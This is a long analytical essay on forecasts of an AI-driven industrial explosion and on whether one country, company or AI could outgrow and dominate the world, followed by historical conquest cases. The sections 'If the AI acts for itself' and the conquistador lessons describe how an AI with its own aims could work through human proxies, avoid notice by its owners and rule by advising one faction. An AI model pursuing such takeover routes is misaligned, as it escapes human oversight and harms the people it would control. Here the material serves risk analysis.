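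In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would first take to double, both assuming today's machinery and plentiful AI to run it. The first estimate uses United States manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half of the physical capital it used. This suggests a doubling time of about two years, or about one if AI ran the factories better. The second starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works day and night and as well as a very productive person. It would pay for itself in about five months. But a rapidly growing robot industry would have to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones. After adjusting for this and for cheaper AI management, they again arrive at about a year. The number of robots in the world most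 recently took six years to double.

Growth would then become superexponential, speeding up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on cost records from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. The number of robots would then have grown 512-fold in a little over five years.

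The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Smaller things can generally copy themselves faster, so Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a speed limit. They suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and both animals have brains. The comparison shows that physics allows such speeds, but rats only reproduce themselves, using food that other organisms have already made, while a machine economy also has to produce steel, chips and power stations.

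### An estimate from industrial accounts

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), based his estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) on the US government's input-output tables for 2017. These tables record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. In his model, robots and computers replace human workers in every industry, and all other production methods stay the same. Binder then used a method of John von Neumann's to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest if it reinvested everything it made.

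The result was an economy that doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed this, because they are a small part of the total cost. Reinvesting only half the output lengthened the doubling time to 20 months, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants lengthened it to nearly two years. None of these figures requires a new invention beyond the AI and robots.

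The actual economy has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth, with too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* examines how long it would take to change. In a simplified version, investors put a share i of today's output Y into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes:

dK/dt = gK + iY

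The sector matches the existing economy once its capital reaches kY, where k is the amount of capital the economy needs per unit of yearly output. Solving for the time this takes gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/i)

If investors put 13 per cent of output into the automated sector, about the share the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. The doubling time rises only with the logarithm of the cut in investment, because most of the automated sector's capital comes from its own growth.

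Binder then modelled 71 sectors separately, holding people's consumption at its present level. He used energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand.

| Energy production compared with today | Current working hours | All equipment running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
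| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy takes years because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. Binder's most plausible range for the first doubling is four to five years, even with equipment running day and night. This allows for construction delays and some growth in consumption. The second doubling takes about half as long. Saving more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the factories that make machinery can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings for parts shortens the time by at most a few months.

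Because of the slow start, anyone hoping to win power through production would need several years of visible construction, which would give governments and rivals time to react. An AI acting for itself would find this construction very hard to hide, while a state would have less need to hide it.

Binder's calculation assumes that full automation already works and that a planner puts every investment in the best place. It also treats each industry as a single block, so it could miss a bottleneck inside one, such as the highly specialised equipment that prints advanced chips. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, fairly commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The tables are good evidence that materials and machinery would not by themselves keep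 growth near today's rate, but they don't show whether companies will automate all the work or whether governments will let them.

### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Other economists have modelled total output. Robin Hanson built one of the first such models in 2001. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, machines at first do only the jobs that suit them best, but eventually do most jobs. Growth then rises from 4.3 per cent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson put at 40 per cent.

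Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output more than 30 per cent above its previous maximum within a year. They show that it could happen without any technological progress, if society could build digital workers cheaply enough. In their model, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year when

cost per digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. From hardware prices and a best guess of how much computation the human brain does, they put the cost at about $15,000, so a savings rate of 20 per cent would be enough. The result is sensitive to that guess. If a digital worker needed ten times as much hardware at the same prices, society would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they warn against high confidence in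 that number.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a more cautious model. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace workers and researchers and copy itself. He ran 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. On average, Agent World's output in 2045 was 3.55 times Tool World's. In about 2 per cent of the simulations it was slightly lower than Tool World's, because the AI agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could support and how much society invested in computing.

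At the low end is the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 estimate Sytsma gives as 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points of growth.

| Estimate | What AI does | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Helps with some tasks, at about its 2023 level of ability | 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points extra |
| Sytsma, Tool World | Assists workers and researchers | 2.0 per cent a year, against 1.8 without AI |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Can replace workers and researchers | 5.8 per cent a year on average (median 4.6) |
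| Erdil and Besiroglu | Replaces labour in most or all tasks | Above 30 per cent a year, with about even odds this century |
| Hanson | Eventually does most jobs | About 40 per cent a year |
| Binder | Does all the work in physical production | Physical output doubles about every year |

The largest part of the gap between growth estimates comes from each author's assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Binder objects that low estimates essentially assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. Acemoglu and Sytsma nearly agree if AI remains an assistant, but even simple models produce very fast growth if AI can do every job. Forecasts of slow growth therefore rest mostly on the prediction that AI will not replace people completely, at least not soon. Recent progress makes it unreasonable to assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities, but it doesn't establish that AI will be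 able to do every job.

Reinvestment explains much of the remaining difference between Sytsma's and Binder's results. Sytsma's simulated society invests 20 to 30 per cent of its output in general, and 0.3 to 10 per cent in computing, while Binder's fastest economy reinvests everything. Some of Sytsma's simulations also assume that an AI worker needs an enormous amount of hardware. Sytsma and Binder also measure slightly different things. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), because goods that machines make in huge numbers become very cheap. An economy could produce a hundred times as many drones without its GDP rising a hundredfold, and the number of drones is the more useful figure for assessing military power.

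Charles Jones calls the tasks that AI can't do "weak links", because production is like a chain in which the worst necessary step limits the whole. He, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones showed that an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow slowly if the last few tasks were essential and improved slowly. As the automated goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever remains expensive. Similarly, experiments end up taking nearly all the time in the 100-week project.

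Binder replies that automation also frees workers for the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of labour limited it. This works for tasks that need ordinary human effort and that people can learn. It doesn't help if production is limited by a rare skill, a machine that takes two years to build or a drug trial that has to follow patients for a decade.

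Governments could also choose slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously as an obstacle, but they think that blocking explosive growth would usually require lasting worldwide coordination. Binder argues that if a country refused the robots, its neighbours would grow rich without it, and that some country would eventually accept them. Both arguments assume that leaders value growth and security more than the status quo, but many past governments have not.

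### Research or broad automation

People who expect fast change disagree about whether research or economic productivity would drive it. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have argued that automated research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed this general view in 2025, arguing that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the economy, and much less from research.

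The case for research rests on speed. AI developers can copy software instantly, and they can automate their own work without waiting for customers, regulators or builders. Sytsma's simulations also seem to offer some support. Growth was only slightly higher than in Tool World where AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they made up more than 90 per cent, it was more than 15 percentage points a year higher by 2045. That larger advantage may not come from research alone, because the simulations with the most AI researchers also had the cheapest AI, which would be widely used in factories and offices too.

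The case for broad automation is that adding workers and machines raises output more than adding research does. With a return to research of 0.32, doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25 per cent, while doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output. In Binder's model, output doubles every year without any research. Automating production also relieves bottlenecks in research by supplying chips, electricity and laboratories.

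The two sides are partly answering different questions. A few thousand automated researchers might design a new weapon long before automation had much effect on national income, so automated research could affect power while barely showing up in economic statistics. Producing that weapon in large numbers would depend on industrial capacity. Davidson and Hadshar also note that some technologies may not advance quickly until the industrial explosion has begun, because their experiments need a lot of physical infrastructure. Software and mathematics need very little, so a lead in research alone would probably show up there first.

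### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to calculate whether AI research is already accelerating itself. They rewrote the condition for acceleration as a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

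They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. For the return to research, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which gives 1. They set the last quantity at 6.5, based on data on how capability rises with computing power, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Acceleration then requires each additional point to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived.

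For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to double research productivity. At present, it increases productivity by only about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating in this way, but they think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out reaching the threshold in the near future.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. One of the studies listed in the paper puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the current 9 per cent would already exceed. But the threshold would be higher if total research effort is growing faster than assumed, because the return to research would then be lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal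 coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people are often poor judges of that. AI companies could settle much of this by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour.

Cunningham and colleagues say the loop between earning and research is clearly operating inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year, although outside investors still pay for most of their spending. The loop is weak so far in the wider economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

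An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving AI algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but improve much less at work that depends on scarce data or slow feedback. Bostrom's technology research superpower covers far more than algorithms, so a company could pass the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues describe and still have to wait for materials tests and prototypes.

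## Models of one country or company outgrowing its rivals

If every country's output doubled each year, all would become richer but none would gain on the others. Fast growth can bring dominance only if one country, alliance or company outgrows the rest. Tom Davidson's Forethought post on outgrowing the world examines whether a country could do this. He left out military intervention by rivals to see how far economics alone could take a country.

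Equal exponential growth preserves relative size, just as it does for two AI projects that both double their capability every year. Superexponential growth is different because the percentage rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates it with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time in years and k is a constant that sets the pace. At any moment the growth rate equals k × Y, so an economy with twice the output grows at twice the rate. The reason to expect something like this is the loop in which a fully automated economy spends its output on more machine workers. With k = 0.01, two economies with starting outputs of 2 and 1 grow at first by 2 per cent and 1 per cent a year, and then develop like this:

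| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

By year 40, the twofold lead has become sixfold. The larger economy's output would become infinite in year 50, so growth must hit some limit before then, and the final gap depends on when it does. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years before one country could account for nearly all of it. He thinks much faster growth is eventually possible, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

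### Trade and self-sufficiency

In the equation, each country grows only from its own output. But countries that trade can use each other's machines and materials, so the size that matters is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, and both sides had the same AI, the starting outputs would be 1 and 3. With the same k as before, the United States would reach only 1.4 after 30 years, while the rest of the world would reach 30. So when the other countries trade with each other, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow them, and being the largest single country is not enough.

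A lead in AI might lift one country over that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. He presumably multiplies the ratio of US output to everyone else's by eight, taking it from 1:3 to 8:3, because multiplying the US share of 25 per cent by eight would give more than 100 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. China could also cross the threshold if it led in AI, and perhaps even if it didn't. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI.

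Even a large economy can't make everything it needs. Essential steps in making advanced chips take place in many countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would keep that share, so it could outgrow the others once it recovered. It could also threaten to stop trading to negotiate terms that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually and accept slower growth for a while.

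Davidson thinks a country might find this loss small. Making up a threefold loss takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. But under his own equation, if an early break cuts both outputs to a third and growth restarts from there, the twofold lead takes 120 years to become sixfold instead of 40. The losses might also be unequal, since a country whose lead depends on AI would suffer more than most from losing its chip supply.

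### Copying the leader

Countries behind the technological frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technology. AI methods have spread in a similar way. Davidson mentions DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques, and OpenAI's o1, whose announcement included a graph that made it much easier to build similar systems. A company that sells access to its AI also gives customers a chance to train their own systems on its answers.

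A government could forbid such sales. The country would then produce less, but it might end up with a larger share of future world output because its rivals would learn less. American companies would lobby against losing the business, and many Americans would dislike making other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance. For these reasons, Davidson considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to his argument. He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance led by the United States is most likely to try this, by extending current controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might also do it.

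Without such an effort, Davidson expects the technology to spread widely, because AI is most valuable when combined with things that other countries own. Most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by having its systems direct workers in German factories. Those factories would build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for this business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. An export ban would cost the AI companies a lot of revenue and could send their customers to Chinese competitors.

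A factory's location doesn't determine who controls it. Davidson asks whether American companies could use their profits to buy most of the world's physical capital, or instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy a design. Germany, for example, could tax or expropriate foreign-owned factories on its soil if it remained strong enough to enforce its laws against the owners.

### Leaks at human speed

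Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had earlier given a reason to expect much less copying. He considered the future that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected, which was like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world at 30 per cent or more. His argument starts from the claim that a 30-year technological lead has sometimes been enough for one country to defeat everyone else. At 10 to 100 times the pace, an equivalent lead would take only 0.3 to 3 years to build up.

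Kokotajlo then argued that a project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying would not speed up along with research. People would still work in human institutions and use much the same internet. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He added that the leader would not have to sell its inventions quickly, since investors already support AI companies through years of losses.

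He also answered Hanson's objection that one project would need to innovate faster than the whole world. In his toy model, every project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas, even if its rivals together discover more.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world makes 30 important discoveries a year and the leader has 90 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If dominance takes a 30-year lead at this pace, the leader needs 900 secrets. When research speeds up tenfold, a three-year lead becomes enough, but three years now amounts to 900 discoveries. The leader still needs ten times as many secrets as it has. Kokotajlo thinks that if it makes only a small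 fraction of the world's discoveries, getting them is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been during the twentieth century.

He still holds a narrower version of his conclusion. He thinks a company that did about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He also still expects slow leaks to help the leader, but is unsure whether they help enough to offset the shrinking of its lead.

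How much they help depends on whether the people doing the copying have advanced AI. Suppose a leader's research runs at 100 times the normal pace, and human engineers need a year to understand and reproduce one of its products. By the time they finish, the leader has made a century of progress at the old pace, and the copy is obsolete. If the engineers have AI that makes them 50 times faster, they finish in about a week, and the leader has gained only two years. Davidson's picture of wide diffusion is plausible if many countries can use AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo's is plausible if developers keep their best systems to themselves. At present, companies sell access to most of their strongest models but hold some back, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either.

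### Splinter groups and space

A bloc that outgrows the world might set a dangerous precedent for its own members, since a majority of them could later outgrow the rest in the same way. Bostrom thought this kind of fear would restrain human conspirators, but Davidson finds the argument less convincing for a bloc. A single country faces little of this risk, because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. Members of an alliance may trust one another because they share an ideology, such as democracy, or because AI lets them make binding promises. They might also accept the risk, as people do when they stage coups. Still, an alliance might become less secure once its common rival had fallen behind.

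A country could also pull ahead of its rivals by taking resources in space, even if its economy on Earth grew no faster than theirs. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to seize the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth combined, if it had enough raw materials to collect and use it. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Other countries might insist on their share, especially if they saw that losing it would leave them helpless. But being first might bring a large advantage, and the leader could try to reduce their opposition by promising to respect their sovereignty.

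Space could make a temporary lead permanent, even if each country claimed only a share proportional to its economic output. Technology may eventually reach its limits, and slower countries would then catch up. But a leader that had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system while producing 90 per cent of world output would keep the energy from that share after losing its technological lead. Expansion into space therefore matters most to a country that is already far ahead.

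### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

Davidson's equation has no term for copying, although he considers copying the main obstacle. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND in which self-reinforcing growth widens the leader's lead and copying narrows it. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback within the economy keeps widening its lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time without a large outside shock. A leader with this advantage would be able to dominate, but Sytsma does not claim that it would want to.

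The model has two blocs and follows three gaps between them. The technology gap x compares how good their technology is, the deployment gap z compares how widely they use AI, and the hardware gap h compares how much computing infrastructure they have to run it on. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means the two are equal. After the leader's initial head start has faded, and in slightly simplified notation, the gaps change as follows:

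dx/dt = a·x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + b·z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + c·h

The number a describes how a technology gap changes by itself. If followers learn by copying, a is negative, and at −0.14 the gap halves about every five years. If better AI helps the leader build even better AI, a is positive, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The numbers b and c are always negative in his simulations, because followers also adopt AI and build data centres.

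The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it more widely (β), although it learns only from systems it has the hardware to run. Better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and a shortage of hardware limits that use (τ). The leader also spends part of its extra income on more hardware (μ). When capital adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per person, y, equals x + z, so a leader with technology three times as good and twice as much effective labour per person, counting AI as labour, has six times the follower's income per person.

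Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to how fast investors build up other capital and whether hardware is scarce:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Technology and deployment may reinforce each other | The leader's income may relieve its own shortage and extend its lead |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same feedback operates, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology reinforce one another gradually |

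With plentiful hardware, the gap can widen even if a is negative, provided that

β × ρ > a × b

The left side is the strength of the loop between using AI and improving it, and the right side is the strength of catching up. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, β and ρ are both 0.9 while a and b are both −0.2. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its technology spreads quickly. In another scenario, where AI progress has stalled, the figures are 0.005 and 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

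One might expect a chip shortage to hold the leader back, and it does slow it down. But a richer bloc can spend more on overcoming the shortage. With scarce hardware and capital that adjusts quickly, the lead can keep growing if

β × μ > a × (c + μ)

The shortage then helps the leader stay ahead, because the follower can't afford to build hardware as fast. Slow investment in other capital delays the income gap but doesn't remove the feedback that causes it.

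### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. He varied the length of the leader's head start and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio within 20 years. It could then spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware with a tenth of its own income.

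| Head start | Capital adjusts | Follower catches up | Gap widens, below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Quickly | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slowly | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Quickly | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slowly | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
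| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more likely but barely affects how often the follower catches up. The follower does so in about a fifth of the simulations. In the simulations between these two outcomes, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's.

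Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion and took about ten years on average. In 80 others, the leader pulled away by spending its income on hardware, which generally took longer. Only two depended solely on the loop between deployment and technology, because a leader that expands its use of AI quickly tends to run short of hardware.

These shares are not probabilities, and the high rate of divergence comes largely from the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew the parameter a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. Any positive value makes the gap unstable in his model, whatever the other parameters are. He based the lower limit on how quickly knowledge loses its value, but the upper limit comes from a speculative calculation. It starts with a fourfold speed-up in software progress, then assumes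 that half of that progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying. If copying removed nearly all of the advantage, many more followers would catch up.

In Sytsma's equations, a gap that starts to widen can also keep widening forever, and catching up never becomes relatively easier as the leader gets further ahead. He acknowledges that if copying intensified as the gap grew, the gap could settle at a large but finite size. The simulations are better evidence that a lead can sustain itself without an intelligence explosion than of how likely any lead is to last.

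### Intervening after the leader is ahead

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and construction. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20.

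| Cause of the gap | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When an intelligence explosion was under way, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average if it didn't prevent it. Starting strong denial earlier worked better, preventing about a quarter of these gaps. Sytsma concludes that acting early can matter more than acting forcefully, and that waiting for proof of a decisive advantage may mean acting too late.

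The contrast between the two causes comes partly from the model's assumptions. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, while *a* can be as high as 0.5, so the policy is usually too weak to turn a positive value negative. A policy that stopped the leader's automated research would work better in the model, but it might require sabotage or war. The results without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 simulations.

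It is also unclear how the follower would carry out these policies. Chip restrictions work for a country that controls something its rival needs, and a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income may control little that the leader needs. In the simulations, the policies cost the follower nothing and the leader never retaliates. However, the model also leaves out alliances that weaker countries might form.

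Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, although his analysis suggests that partial replacement would change the size and timing of the advantage without necessarily preventing it. His most consequential assumption is that AI stays under human control. In the model, AI systems reliably pursue their operators' objectives, with no misuse or accidents, so a stronger AI always benefits the bloc that owns it. If the leader deployed systems it couldn't control, its rising income would be a poor measure of its government's power.

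Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance. Forethought's podcast suggests that having twice a rival's output could roughly amount to a 30-year technological lead. That number may come from Davidson's figure of 30 years for a typical doubling of output in recent history. But a country that has twice the output because it has twice the people might have no technological lead.

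### One company against the world

In a bonus section of his post, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get ahead by automating its research first, then buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. Meanwhile it would fight competition lawsuits and try to make the government dependent on its services. Once it had secured the monopoly, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

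It would still need factories, robots and power stations, and it would have to acquire more of them than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Spending $1 trillion a year, more than the United States government spends on physical capital, wouldn't come close. The company would have to buy machines that could build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of such capital and then has nine months left:

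$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Eight doublings would turn $1 trillion into only $256 trillion, so to reach $400 trillion in nine months, the company's capital has to double about once a month. Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI is one doubling a year, which is also the headline result that Moorhouse discusses with Binder. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world did not grow. If it started with $10 trillion, its capital would still have to double about every seven weeks to get there in nine months.

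Davidson originally judged this outcome unlikely but surprisingly plausible. He later added that he should have assumed the more capable AI that would exist once AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, and that this made sufficiently fast doubling more plausible. A better AI might design machines that reproduce faster, but nobody has shown that a whole industrial economy can double in a month.

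A company can refuse sales that would help its rivals more easily than a country can, because it doesn't have to persuade thousands of independent firms. But it would still need suppliers, and a firm that owned essential machinery could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a second AI company to arrive. The AI company's own government would also have strong national security reasons to step in, since factories on that scale could produce weapons. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo can imagine a company getting around this by gaining control of the United States government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some illegal methods, though he doesn't expect a company to fight it.

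### If the AI acts for itself

In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI systems that the company built or bought have usually taken it over first. This is the simplest way to apply these models to an AI with its own aims. Machines that double in number every month would multiply as fast under an AI's control as under a company's, and the AI would gain as much from keeping its discoveries secret, although a thief could still copy the AI itself.

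The AI could take the lawful parts of the route, such as joining a trading bloc, buying a factory or challenging a regulator in court, only if people or organisations acted for it. It would have to keep control of them for as long as it depended on their workers and suppliers. A nine-month expansion might be over before the owners or the government understood what was happening, but an eight-year one would give them many chances to notice that the profits weren't serving the shareholders.

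Machines in space would be harder for any government to seize, but an AI would have to use launch sites on Earth to get them there. Sytsma's model doesn't cover attempts by the leading country to stop its own AI, because in his simulations only the follower tries to slow the leader down. If the leading country's AI were working against its own people, they would have as much reason to stop it as their rivals would.

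## Historical cases of technical and commercial leads turned into rule

A growth model can show a leader becoming richer than everyone else, but not how the leader comes to rule them. Some conquerors in history took over large societies without first outgrowing them economically, while some countries with enormous leads never ruled their rivals.

### Three small expeditions

Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean each began his conquests in the early sixteenth century with a tiny share of the world's resources and nothing like godlike technology. Kokotajlo studied them because he thought many people wrongly assumed that an AI starting in one laboratory, with little money, would need such technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

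| Campaign | European soldiers | Opponents | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, final assault on the Aztec capital, 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 warriors | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors |
| Pizarro, arrival in Peru, 1532 | 168 | An empire larger than the Aztecs', in civil war | Some Inca generals, later on |
| Afonso, Indian Ocean, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 | Usually much larger forces, some with more cannon | Allies from local conflicts |

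Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. He entered Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, as a guest, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. When a larger Spanish force came to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The people of the capital drove him out in 1520, but he returned the next year with a huge army of local allies. Pizarro also kidnapped the Inca emperor and ruled through him, then killed him and ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the Inca capital. The Spanish took until 1572 to secure the region.

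Afonso pursued a more limited Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports and shut other traders out of the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 but failed to capture Aden in 1513, so rival merchants could still use the Red Sea. Kokotajlo's claim that Afonso completed the plan by 1513 therefore overstates his success. Portugal gained ports and influence over shipping, but most people inland remained under their own rulers.

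Kokotajlo thinks better technology was necessary for these conquests but could not have been enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo's non-expert guess is that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

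Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. They will obey a newcomer if they expect everyone else to do so. Each victory also brings allies for the next battle, so the newcomer never has to be stronger than all its opponents at once. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could gain power in a similar way by advising one human faction in a war against others. By the end, the AI might be the real ruler, using the people who obey it to put down those who don't.

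### Allies, division and disease

The Spanish made up little more than 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without local allies, above all the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had resisted the Aztec empire for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs first fought the Spanish, then joined them and provided food, a refuge, knowledge of the land and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that local people saw the war as their own civil war, in which the Spanish played an important but secondary part.

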